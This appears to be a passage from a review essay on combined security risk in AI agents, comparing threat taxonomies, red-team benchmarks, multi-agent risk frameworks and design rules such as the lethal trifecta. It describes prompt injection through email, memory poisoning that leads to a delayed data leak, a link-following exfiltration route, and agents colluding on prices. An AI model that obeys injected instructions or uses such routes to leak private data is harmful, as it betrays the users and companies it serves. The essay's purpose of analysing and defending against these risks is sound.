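The central claim is that the groups form a cascade. Untrusted interfaces let an attacker's material reach the model, the model's weaknesses lead it to make bad decisions based on that material, and the agent's access and powers allow those decisions to cause harm. In the office assistant example, a stranger's email (R1) leads the model to follow an outsider's instructions (R2), and the private file leaves the company (R5).

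Unlike a flat list, this map places each risk in a sequence. It also shows designers which choices affect likelihood and which affect severity. For example, a company that needs outside email could still reduce the harm by restricting file access.

Kim and colleagues derive these links from how agents work and illustrate the cascade with EchoLeak, but they don't measure how strong the links are. For example, they don't estimate how often a model that follows the wrong instruction goes on to leak data. A tester could measure this by running the same assistant on the same tasks with and without a hidden instruction that it obeys, and comparing how often private data gets out. The rate would differ between an assistant that can email anyone and one that can write only to colleagues, so no single estimate would apply to every assistant.

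Some risks also enter the cascade partway through or feed back into it. A hallucination can start without an untrusted interface, as when the assistant confuses two employees and sends one of them the other's file. Corrupted data, which the map treats as a consequence, can also become a new entry point. Kim and colleagues include poisoned memory under R6 and list persistent memory among the interfaces in R1. The false note in the office assistant's memory therefore both results from the first email and starts the later leak. An assessor who went through the three groups only once would stop at the note and miss the serious harm caused by the leak a week later.

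The seven scales also overlap. Kim and colleagues concede that although a designer can in principle set each scale separately, in practice one may depend on another. An agent that can choose any tool will usually also take in data from unvetted sources, because tools return data. Adding up the seven ratings would therefore count some of the exposure twice. More flexibility also doesn't always mean more risk. Persistent memory lets an attacker plant false information, but it could also let an assistant remember that a sender had tried to deceive it.

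Kim and colleagues' survey of defences raises a similar problem. They match output guardrails, which check an agent's answers and tool calls before these take effect, with four of the seven risks (R2, R4, R5 and R6). An attacker who gets past the guardrail therefore weakens the protection against all four risks at once. Safety engineers call this kind of shared weakness a common cause. Kim and colleagues report that adaptive attacks often get past model-based input detectors, and that output guardrails have similar limitations. An assessor who rated the four risks separately, and counted the same guardrail as protection against each, would underestimate the chance of several failures happening together.

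### Adding causes and order

AgentDoG, a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by agents, classifies risks by their source, the way the agent fails and the harm that follows. In the office assistant example, these are the stranger's email, the assistant's mistake in obeying it and the leaked file. AgentDoG therefore avoids the OWASP list's mixing of causes and consequences, and it is simpler than the four labels of Baek and colleagues. But the assistant fails twice, once when it saves the instruction and again when it sends the file, and a record of one source, one failure and one harm cannot show how the two failures are connected.

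Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security), records the connections directly in a causal threat graph. Each node is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system. An arrow from one node to another means that compromising the first can compromise the second, and a note on the arrow gives the attacker's technique and the conditions that must already hold for it to work. The graph also marks the arrows that a safeguard could block.

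For the office assistant, one path runs from the stranger's email to the model and then to outgoing mail. Another runs from the email to the model, to memory, back to the model in a later session, and then to outgoing mail. The model appears twice in the second path because the graph cannot contain loops. An assessor can see from these paths that a filter on memory affects only the longer one, while a check on outgoing mail affects both.

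Dehghantanha also divides attackers' goals into enablers and outcomes. Gaining privileges, securing lasting access and compromising a supplier are enablers, because they make further attacks possible. Stealing data, draining resources and committing fraud are outcomes. Corrupting the agent's decisions can be either. The distinction helps with rating threats, because an enabler may do no harm by itself but make several outcomes much more likely. For example, the false note about the accounts department gains an attacker almost nothing until the employee pays an invoice.

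From the graph, Dehghantanha derives a measure called privilege escalation distance. It is the number of arrows on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π),

where u ranges over the untrusted inputs and π over the privileged actions. A larger number is supposed to mean more barriers. The office assistant scores 2, because the email reaches outgoing mail through the model alone. Suppose the employer blocks all outgoing mail during any exchange that contains a stranger's message. The short path disappears and the score rises to 4, which is a real improvement, although the attack with the week's delay still works.

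The measure has two weaknesses for assessing combined risk. First, it counts only the shortest path, so adding memory to an assistant that already has a two-step path leaves the score unchanged, even though the attacker now has a second route. Second, it normally counts every arrow as 1, however hard the step is. A two-step path with a 30 per cent chance of success at each step, given success at any earlier step, works 9 per cent of the time. A four-step path with an 80 per cent chance at each step works 41 per cent of the time, but the measure rates it as safer because it is longer.

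The graph rests on less evidence than the larger surveys. Dehghantanha started with about 100 candidate sources and kept 14 peer-reviewed papers, five preprints, three standards or industry documents and a few technical blogs. The review grades them from A, for peer-reviewed work with public materials or formal proofs, to D, for industry reports. The evidence for attacks on tools and on retrieved documents is mostly graded A or B, while the evidence for defences against threats that involve several agents or the system's whole life cycle is mostly graded C. A team using the graph can be fairly confident that some of the links it shows are real, but less confident that the proposed safeguards would block them.

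### How much the frameworks cover

Researchers have also checked existing taxonomies for omissions. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 security and governance frameworks, including OWASP's agentic initiative, MITRE ATLAS and several sets of US government guidance. They scored each framework against 193 threat items in nine categories. A score of 1 means minimal guidance on the item, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific way to reduce the threat.

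They define coverage as the share of items on which a framework scores at least 2, so OWASP's coverage of 65.3 per cent includes a good deal of indirect advice. The table shows the items with a score of 3 separately for the four highest-ranked frameworks.

| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's AI office (CDAO) | 62.2% | 4.7% |
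| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat framework for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP gives direct, specific advice on 28 of the 193 items. ATLAS moves up to second place by this stricter standard because Nguyen and colleagues credit its explicit catalogue of techniques. The lowest of the 16, a set of responsible AI guidelines from the Defense Department's innovation unit, covers 6.2 per cent of the items even on the looser definition.

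The study's abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category. This cannot be literally true, because a framework that covered at most half of each category could not cover 65.3 per cent of the whole. OWASP also averages 2.16 on the 19 items about identity and the origin of information, so it must score at least 2 on 11 of them, which is more than half. The abstract probably refers to another result in the study, that no category reaches 1.6 when scores are averaged across all 16 frameworks. That average reflects typical coverage and is weak evidence about the best framework.

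Non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340) have the lowest averages. A non-deterministic agent may act differently when given the same task twice. In NIST's terms, non-determinism is more a predisposing condition than a threat, because it makes other failures harder to predict and weakens the evidence from any single test. Nguyen and colleagues attribute its low score to the frameworks' age and origin, since most assume a system whose behaviour is fixed. Even the highest average, 1.578 for memory poisoning, is well below 2.

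The reliability of the percentages depends on the list of 193 items. Nguyen and colleagues prompted a generative AI model to find threats in a long technical description of multi-agent systems, and it produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an agentic AI certification then initially reviewed them, removing or correcting poor ones. This method can find threats that no expert had listed, but it can also produce several versions of the same threat. The 193 items appear to be headings that cover very different numbers of threats. One heading in the workflow category contains threats numbered up to at least 149, while the next heading has ten. Each heading counts equally towards coverage.

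The scores also rate the text of each framework, so specific advice gets a 3 whether or not it works. A company that follows OWASP closely therefore has no reason to conclude that it has removed 65 per cent of its risk.

If the company used the OWASP and CDAO guidance together, the separate percentages would set only loose limits on the combined coverage. If OWASP's material already covers everything in the CDAO toolkit, the combined coverage is still 65.3 per cent. If the two overlap as little as possible, it is about 97 per cent, because Nguyen and colleagues found five items that no framework covers. The actual figure is probably in between, as the toolkit scores best on data leakage and non-determinism while OWASP leads in most other categories. The company would need item-by-item scores to calculate it.

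### Where researchers have run tests

A threat can appear in every taxonomy without anyone having tried it on an agent. To see which threats researchers have tried, Baek and colleagues selected 22 studies that carried out at least one concrete attack and released some public material, such as code or attack prompts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, standard sets of tasks and attacks that different researchers can reuse. Ten of the benchmarks belong to the 22 studies, so the two sets are largely the same evidence.

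The tests focus mainly on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested a single agent, and the other six tested several agents together. Ten of the 11 benchmarks use single agents. The exception, TAMAS, tests groups of agents on 300 adversarial tasks and 100 harmless ones.

For the office assistant, the evidence is good for some threats in the table and almost absent for others. Researchers have tested hidden instructions in email and tool output thousands of times. AgentDojo has 629 security cases, and MCPTox, a benchmark for poisoned tools, has 1,348 cases built on 45 live servers. By contrast, no entry in the reviewers' summary of the 22 studies mentions misleading a person into approving an action, even though many companies rely on that approval as their last safeguard.

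Combinations of threats get even less coverage. Of the six studies with several agents, one is about private data leaking from memory and none lists memory poisoning, even though a poisoned store shared by several agents could affect all of them. Seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and only two of those involved more than one agent. The reviewers list "mixed attacks", in which an attacker uses several methods at once, for only one study, Agent Security Bench.

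Tests of lasting compromise are also uncommon. To test the office assistant example, where the note takes effect a week later, a tester has to plant the note, end the session, start a new task and check whether the note still has an effect. AgentLAB, a benchmark for long attacks, separates these phases by injecting false memories first and exploiting them in a later scenario. Baek and colleagues point out that a test that stops when the agent accepts the false memory has not shown that the compromise lasts.

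None of these gaps proves that the whole field has neglected a threat, and Baek and colleagues repeatedly limit their findings to the studies they selected. The count would exclude a careful study of human approval if it was published without code or data. This requirement may bias the sample towards attacks that are easy to automate, because an experiment with human participants is harder to package for reuse than a set of malicious emails.

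The number of empty combinations is also an unreliable guide to what to test next. The four-part scheme allows 8 × 7 × 8 × 5 = 2,240 combinations, counting one label from each dimension and excluding the label for unclassified systems. Twenty-two studies could not fill them all, and many make no practical sense. A better way would be to start from a system that people use, trace the paths to serious harm, and identify which steps on those paths nobody has tested together.

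### What counts as a successful attack

Even where tests exist, their results are hard to compare. Most benchmarks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but they define the goal differently. AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task in the simulated environment. The AiTM experiment that Baek and colleagues coded checks whether agents changed their answers to multiple-choice questions as the attacker specified. MAMA measures how much of the invented personal data the attacking agent recovered. An average of the three rates would have no clear meaning.

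Baek and colleagues propose separating three levels of attack success. In a model compromise, the attacker's text changes what the model writes. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action. System impact means that a harmful or unauthorised change has verifiably taken place. Each level depends on the one before it, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious email changes the office assistant's response in 60 per cent of trials, that half of those changes alter its plan, and that a third of the altered plans end with a file leaving the company. Testers could report a success rate of 60, 30 or 10 per cent from the same trials, depending on which level they counted as success.

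An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many times it is tried. Dehghantanha recommends running each case several times and counting it as a success if any run succeeds, because a real attacker can also try again. An attack that works in 10 per cent of runs will succeed at least once in ten independent runs about 65 per cent of the time, so comparing one product's single-run rate with another's ten-run rate can mislead an assessor about which is safer.

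Results can also seem contradictory when tests measure different things. In AiTM, agents arranged in a chain are particularly vulnerable to an attacker who intercepts messages, while in MAMA, chains are generally among the arrangements that leak less private data. Baek and colleagues see no conflict, because the attackers have different powers and the studies measure different security properties. Neither study shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general, and a design that protects confidentiality may make manipulation easier.

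Agent experiments are harder to repeat than tests of a language model. The same prompt can lead to different actions if the agent's memory, the tools' responses or the messages from other agents have changed. Baek and colleagues therefore want researchers to record the starting memory, permissions, tool versions and sequence of actions along with the model and prompt. Without that record, two groups that get different success rates cannot tell whether their results conflict or whether they tested different systems under the same name. Non-determinism, the least covered category in the comparison of frameworks, also makes experiments harder to repeat.

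### From coverage to likelihood

A review is good evidence of which attacks experts have named and which ones researchers have carried out. If an attack has worked in AgentDojo, nobody can reasonably dismiss it as imaginary, and a company can use the published cases to test its own assistant. Unlike a flat list, a review also lets the reader look up the system attacked, the attacker's assumed powers and the result.

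Estimating the likelihood of a successful attack also requires knowing how often someone tries it, which the reviews do not report. Suppose a benchmark gives a 20 per cent success rate for hidden instructions in email, and the rate carries over to the office assistant. A company that receives one such email a year should expect one successful attack every five years, while one that receives ten a month should expect about two a month.

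Counting papers cannot fill this gap. The 16 studies of single agents do not show that single agents are attacked more often than groups of agents, and the lack of tests on human approval does not mean that misleading summaries are rare. Researchers choose topics partly because they are new, publishable and testable with the tools at hand, while attackers have other motives and may prefer an uninteresting method that works.

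Severity is similarly hard to estimate. A benchmark may count the theft of a lunch menu and the theft of the payroll as one success each. Kim and colleagues explain why access to sensitive data makes a leak worse, but the size of the loss depends on what data the particular assistant can open and who receives it, so the company has to estimate that part itself.

Even reliable success rates for every surface would leave the combined risk uncertain. Suppose one test measures how often the office assistant obeys a malicious email, and another measures how often it acts on a false note that testers wrote directly into its memory. Neither test measures how often the assistant turns such an email into a note that it will later act on. The probability of the whole attack depends on that middle step, which testers can measure only by including both the email and the memory in one test.

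## Taxonomies of multi-agent and catastrophic risk

A test that followed the malicious email from the inbox through memory to the leaked file would involve only one assistant. If everyone in a company has an assistant, their combined behavior can also cause harm, even when each assistant does exactly what its user asked. Three taxonomies from 2025 cover these larger-scale harms. Two classify what can go wrong in populations of agents, and one classifies the ways AI could lead to a catastrophe.

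### Failures between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Its taxonomy therefore covers the spread of a hidden instruction from one assistant to others, but not the presence of that instruction in the first assistant's email. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

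In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Each copy followed the rule it was trained on, and together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, typically by blocking the vehicle's path. Models without this training failed in two of 40.

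Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for any. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. The most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only about 54 per cent of runs.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and one study found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. More capable models should reduce miscoordination because they communicate better, but Hammond and colleagues warn that such models may make conflict and collusion worse, because these come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

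One of their examples of conflict is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose the town has 30 restaurants with 20 tables each. One such assistant holds 30 of the 600 tables for a few hours, which the restaurants would barely notice. Twenty such assistants hold all 600, although their users need only 20, and nobody else can book. None of the assistants has obeyed an attacker or misunderstood its user, and an assessor who tested any one of them would probably pass it.

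### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are invented and set in a company where every employee has an assistant.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide them | Two assistants conceal how flexible their users' deadlines are and fail to agree on a date |
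| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group | Other assistants quote an error in one assistant's summary |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful behaviour | Employees prefer assistants that win the best meeting slots, so pushy ones become common |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two assistants keep moving a meeting in response to each other's changes |
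| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make rigid ones | No assistant believes that another will release a room, so all of them hoard rooms |
| Emergent agency | The group gains goals or abilities that no member has | Assistants with separate permissions together assemble a confidential client list |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | Several compromised assistants each take one harmless-looking step of an attack |

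The factors can combine. For example, Hammond and colleagues describe a conflict that starts because one side has private information, escalates as each side reacts to the other, and continues because neither can make a promise the other believes. The seven factors are therefore better used as labels, several of which can apply to one case, than as separate risks to rate and add up.

Network effects include correlated failures. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents run on the same ones and share their weaknesses. Suppose 500 employees each have an assistant with a 1 per cent chance of obeying a particular malicious email. If the assistants fail independently, about five will obey it. If they all run on one model, and the email works on either all of them or none, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 500 will obey. The average is five in both cases,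 but the shared model could expose every employee's files at once.

### Risks that emerge from feedback

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines harms to a whole system, a large part of it, or society. It looks for emergent risks, which arise when agents interact and cannot be deduced from the behaviour of a single agent.

Darius and colleagues identified 17 risks in three ways. They began with Jochen Fromm's 2005 classification of emergent behaviour, which sorts systems by their feedback. They set aside systems like a mechanical clock, in which the parts drive the whole and nothing feeds back to them. They then looked for cases among AI agents where the behaviour of the whole also changes the behaviour of the parts, and found three risks, including a loop in which agents train on one another's output and all get worse. They took six more risks from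 published research and the other eight from two invented scenarios: an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power, and a welfare state in which both the authorities and the citizens use agents.

Experiments support some of the risks from published research, such as the misuse of shared resources. The scenarios are weaker evidence because Darius and colleagues build them from documented problems with simpler systems, and they say the welfare scenario's risks will not inevitably materialise.

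They sort the 17 risks into seven categories:

- **Communication:** agents exchange too little information, overreact to changes in what they observe, or develop signals that people cannot read.
- **Start-up:** an early mistake spreads through the system and becomes permanent.
- **Limit:** the system gradually settles into a harmful pattern, for example because agents copy one another.
- **Exit:** agents stop trusting the system and leave it.
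- **Coalition-building:** groups of agents oppose one another, dominate the rest or collude.
- **Resource management:** agents waste a shared resource or divide it unfairly.
- **Complexification:** simpler risks combine into a harm at the level of the whole system.

Like the OWASP list, this one mixes different kinds of category. "Start-up" refers to when a problem begins, "exit" to what the agents do, and "resource management" to what they act on. A pricing algorithm that gradually learns to collude could reasonably go under either limit risks or coalition-building.

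Complexification bears most directly on combined risk. Darius and colleagues call the risks in this category "meta-risks", because they do no harm by themselves but turn simple risks into complex ones. In the electricity scenario, an optimistic forecast leads some trading agents to buy, which raises the price. Herding follows, as agents that follow trends buy too and news of the rise attracts more buyers. Meanwhile, one supplier's pricing algorithm tries a higher price, a rival's algorithm learns that matching it is profitable, and both keep raising prices without any person agreeing to fix them. This collusion exploits the rising market that herding creates and pushes prices up further, which encourages more herding.

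The scenario then adds agents that bet against the trend and others that send false signals to profit from other agents. Bubbles of different sizes form and collapse unpredictably. Darius and colleagues describe the result as "an emergent risk greater than sum of its parts". In their account, the extra risk comes from feedback loops that act on one another, so counting the agents or rating each loop separately would miss it.

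This mechanism is plausible, but they do not measure it. They cite evidence of herding in energy markets during crises, and a simulation in which pricing algorithms for electric vehicle charging stations colluded moderately. Neither shows that the two processes amplify each other. To show that, a researcher would have to compare markets with herding alone, collusion alone, both and neither. If herding and collusion each raised prices by 10 per cent on their own but by 35 per cent together, 15 percentage points would come from the interaction.

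### Seven dimensions of catastrophic risk

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) examines six risks that could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin assigns each risk a value on seven dimensions. The table shows the values for two of them.

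| Dimension | What it records | CBRN weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from people, AI or both | People | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether it comes from one agent or from the interaction of several | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
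| Linearity | Whether the causes form a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to third parties | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | First-order |

Chin classifies CBRN weapons on these dimensions using the typical case, in which a malicious person uses a capable model to carry out an attack more effectively. The person intends the harm, the model does what it is asked, and the path to harm is direct. Chin gives cyberattacks the same values except for entity, which is variable because AI agents could in theory carry out an attack without human involvement.

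The dimensions help in choosing safeguards. For intentional risks, Chin suggests checking who is using a model, and for multi-agent risks, mapping how the agents interact. If a newly discovered risk has similar values on the dimensions to an older one, safeguards for the older risk can be reused. But the values don't describe how the harm happens. Chin notes that nanoweapons would have similar values to CBRN weapons but arise in a very different way.

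Some values are also debatable. Chin defines internalised harm as falling mainly on those directly involved in the activity, yet most victims of a released pathogen would have no connection to the model or the attack. For gradual loss of control, Chin's summary gives the values in the table, but the detailed discussion lists both competency and order as variable. An assessor should therefore record the reason for each value as well as the value.

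### From hazard to harm

Chin pairs the dimensions with pathway models, which connect a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event (a change in circumstances) and then to a consequence (the outcome that matters). Chin usually treats a capability as the hazard because it can do good as well as harm. A biological design tool, for example, becomes dangerous when a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen.

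In the pathway for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. With the intermediate steps, the pathway runs as follows:

1. AI systems become good at a wide range of work.
2. Employers adopt them widely.
3. The systems displace people from economically viable jobs.
4. People without work can no longer afford basic necessities.
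5. They lose control over their own lives.

Each step depends on conditions that might not hold. Employers will adopt the systems only if the systems are cheaper or better than staff. Displaced workers might find other jobs, and those who don't might receive an income from the state. Chin sees little scope for prevention at the first step, because most people want capable AI. Chin therefore places most safeguards at later steps, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

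The model is useful for finding places to intervene, but it doesn't include probabilities. Bayesian networks are one way to add them, if data exist. The chain also runs in one direction, although Chin classifies the risk as non-linear. If displaced workers spend less, for example, businesses may cut costs by automating more, so a later step would strengthen an earlier one. The "event" in this pathway could also take decades, with no obvious moment that would trigger an alarm.

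Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A large sell order and the automated selling that followed erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market, which recovered within half an hour. The crash happened in minutes, after a years-long shift to automated trading had made it possible. Hammond and colleagues list the crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, and Darius and colleagues cite it as an example of how herding can end. It is good evidence that interacting algorithms can cause sudden, large losses, but a much weaker precedent for people losing their jobs and autonomy.

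### Compared with component taxonomies

Component taxonomies include some effects that spread between agents. OWASP has an entry for cascading failures, and the top layer of MAESTRO covers interactions between agents. But both mainly cover faults in a particular place, such as a compromised tool or a false message, whereas in the restaurant example nothing is compromised and no message is false.

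Misalignment also looks different in a population of agents. OWASP's "rogue agents" act against their purpose, but Hammond and colleagues point out that even perfectly loyal agents can come into conflict if the people they serve want different things. If many assistants are trying to book the same few restaurant tables, making each one more obedient to its user would not free up any tables and might lead the assistants to compete harder.

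The welfare scenario shows how harm can accumulate without a single serious failure. An authority's agent wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk, and other agencies' agents accept the label without seeing the data behind it. They check people with that label more often and so find more violations, which seems to confirm the label. Some people stop applying for benefits, and the system treats the drop in applications as a drop in need. Darius and colleagues base the scenario partly on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. Reviewing each decision separately might find some errors but would be unlikely to reveal the cycle.

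Considering the whole population of agents can also show that a safeguard against one risk may increase another. Restricting communication between assistants makes it harder for a malicious instruction to spread, but it may also make them worse at coordinating. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents that could not communicate had to collect items scattered over a grid. The agents chased each other instead of splitting up to cover more ground.

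The broader taxonomies don't give testers a clear place to start. A tester can send the office assistant a malicious email and see what happens, but can't test the effect of a selection pressure that way. Responsibility is also harder to assign. With MAESTRO, a company can give each layer to a team, but no single restaurant, user or software supplier is responsible for 600 booked tables. Chin's pathways help somewhat by showing where a developer, an employer or a government could act, although they don't establish which of them should.

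### Measuring population effects

A security team might object that these categories are too abstract to measure. The team can count how often an assistant obeys a malicious email, but emergent distrust has no standard unit, and two assessors might disagree about whether it is present. Chin concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and does not estimate the probability or severity of any risk. Darius and colleagues also concede that general patterns across their scenarios remain hard to find.

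Defenders of the broader taxonomies can reply that component tests, however precise, cannot detect population effects. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well it could answer ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking only one rewrite might accept. Newer models may lose less, but testing one rewrite would still not show whether the errors build up or level off. Darius and colleagues also cite MAEBE, a set of experiments in which adding up the results of individual language models, even with different weights, could not predict how a group of them would behave.

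The reply is convincing about component tests, but it doesn't make every category measurable. Researchers could measure German petrol margins and the collapse of GovSim's resources because they had a defined population, a quantity to record and something to compare it with. "Unpredictable evolution", one of the complexification risks, has none of these until someone specifies them for a particular system.

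A company could do this for its own assistants. For example, it could let one, then ten, then 100 copies of its office assistant book the same 12 meeting rooms, and record how often rooms are booked but empty while employees are looking for one. If this happened more often as the number of copies grew, the company would have measured a population effect and could change its booking rules in response. Hammond and colleagues consider it too expensive to simulate a large population of the most advanced agents, so they suggest training smaller models to stand in for them in a limited setting. The results would then depend on how closely the smaller models behaved like the agents they replaced.

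## Theoretical arguments about combined risk

A company could let 100 copies of its assistant compete for meeting rooms, but it could not run such an experiment for every combination of weaknesses. A theory of how separate risks combine can narrow down which combinations to test. The simplest method is to rate each threat surface and add up the ratings, but several mechanisms make that sum too high or too low.

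### Alternative entry points

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker could get a malicious instruction into the office assistant through an email, a shared document or a tool. Each route has a 5 per cent chance of working in a given year, and one success is enough. Adding the three gives 15 per cent. If the routes are independent, the correct figure is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent.

The sum is too high because it double-counts any year in which two routes work. The error is small here but grows with the probabilities. Three routes at 50 per cent each would add up to 150 per cent, when the true figure is 87.5 per cent.

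Repeated exposure follows the same formula. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) gives the chance that at least one poisoned item has entered an agent's memory after N interactions with outside content as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance per interaction. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance after 1,000 interactions is 63 per cent, whereas adding the individual chances would give 100 per cent. The formula assumes that interactions are independent and that poisoned items are never detected or deleted. A company that erased the memory after every 50 interactions would keep the chance that it contained a poisoned item below 5 per cent at any moment.

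Whether the overlap matters depends on the harm. Stealing the same payroll file twice does little more damage than stealing it once. But if each route exposes a different file and each theft causes separate damage, the total expected loss is still the sum of the expected losses from each route.

### The lethal trifecta

Adding risks together fails much worse when a harm needs several conditions at once. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known case in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses an indirect prompt injection to make the agent send the data out.

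This theft requires all three conditions: untrusted content to carry the outsider's order, private data to steal, and external communication to send the data out. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which an attacker can file. It could also open private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private material.

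Suppose that an assistant with all three conditions has a 4 per cent chance of such a leak each year, and an assistant with fewer than three has none. An assessor who rates each condition alone gets a total of 0. An assessor who rates each condition by how much risk the company would avoid by removing it gets 4 per cent for each, or 12 per cent in total. The actual risk is 4 per cent, and any way of dividing it among the conditions would be a convention, because it arises only when all three are present.

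Because the leak requires every condition, the company can prevent it by removing any one of them. Willison prefers this to filtering. Filter vendors often claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the email until one version gets past the filter, but removing a condition works however many emails arrive.

The company has to be sure that the condition is gone. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Claude could fetch a web address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it, so an attacker could not get Claude to send out private data by putting it in a new address. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by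 following them. Anthropic has since closed this route. An assessor who had recorded "no external communication" because the original restriction looked sensible would have been wrong.

Better models may also make the combination less dangerous. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, based the attacks on 72 scenarios. At 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent if all 720 attempts were independent, or about 4 per cent if only the 72 scenarios were. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package.

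### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

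An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that receives a spam email containing instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker.

| Properties kept | Change to Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It processes mail only from trusted senders | The instruction never reaches the model |
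| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | The attacker gains nothing of value |
| A and B | It can write only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The data cannot reach the attacker |

The rule covers more than the trifecta because C includes changing state. For example, an injected instruction could make an agent delete a database, which may do more damage than a leak even though no data is stolen. Willison (2025) welcomed the rule for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

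Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change state) as "safe". Willison soon objected that this combination can do harm even without access to private data, though he noted that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

Meta's definition of B provides a partial answer, because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter much, such as a test environment. The disagreement is then about what counts as sensitive. Suppose an assistant reads public web pages and edits the company's room calendar, and a hidden instruction makes it cancel every booking. If the calendar is a sensitive system, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. If the calendar is not sensitive, the assistant satisfies the rule and the attack still works. A team that wants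 to avoid supervision therefore has a reason to classify the calendar as not sensitive.

Supervision may also be a weak substitute for removing a property. Anthropic asked 1,053 paid testers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figure while promoting auto mode as an alternative to human approval. However, Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning blindly.

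### Memory and the limits of a session

Meta's rule applies within a session. A new session begins with a fresh context window, the text available to the model, but memory can carry content from one session to the next. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security commentary with the same title as Meta's post, raises the question of whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's internal state.

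The gap remains whichever way Meta answers. On Monday, the office assistant reads a stranger's email and saves the hidden instruction as a note. That session has property A, and also C if saving a note counts as changing state. A week later, a session with no outside content opens a private file and emails it outside the company, so it has B and C. Neither session has more than two properties, but together they have all three.

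The assessor can close this gap by counting the note as untrusted input whenever the assistant retrieves it, so that the later session has all three properties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to memory poisoning, in which untrusted content becomes trusted internal state and a later session inherits authority that no person granted. It proposes keeping the "untrusted" label on such content and requiring an authorisation check before the content can influence a privileged action.

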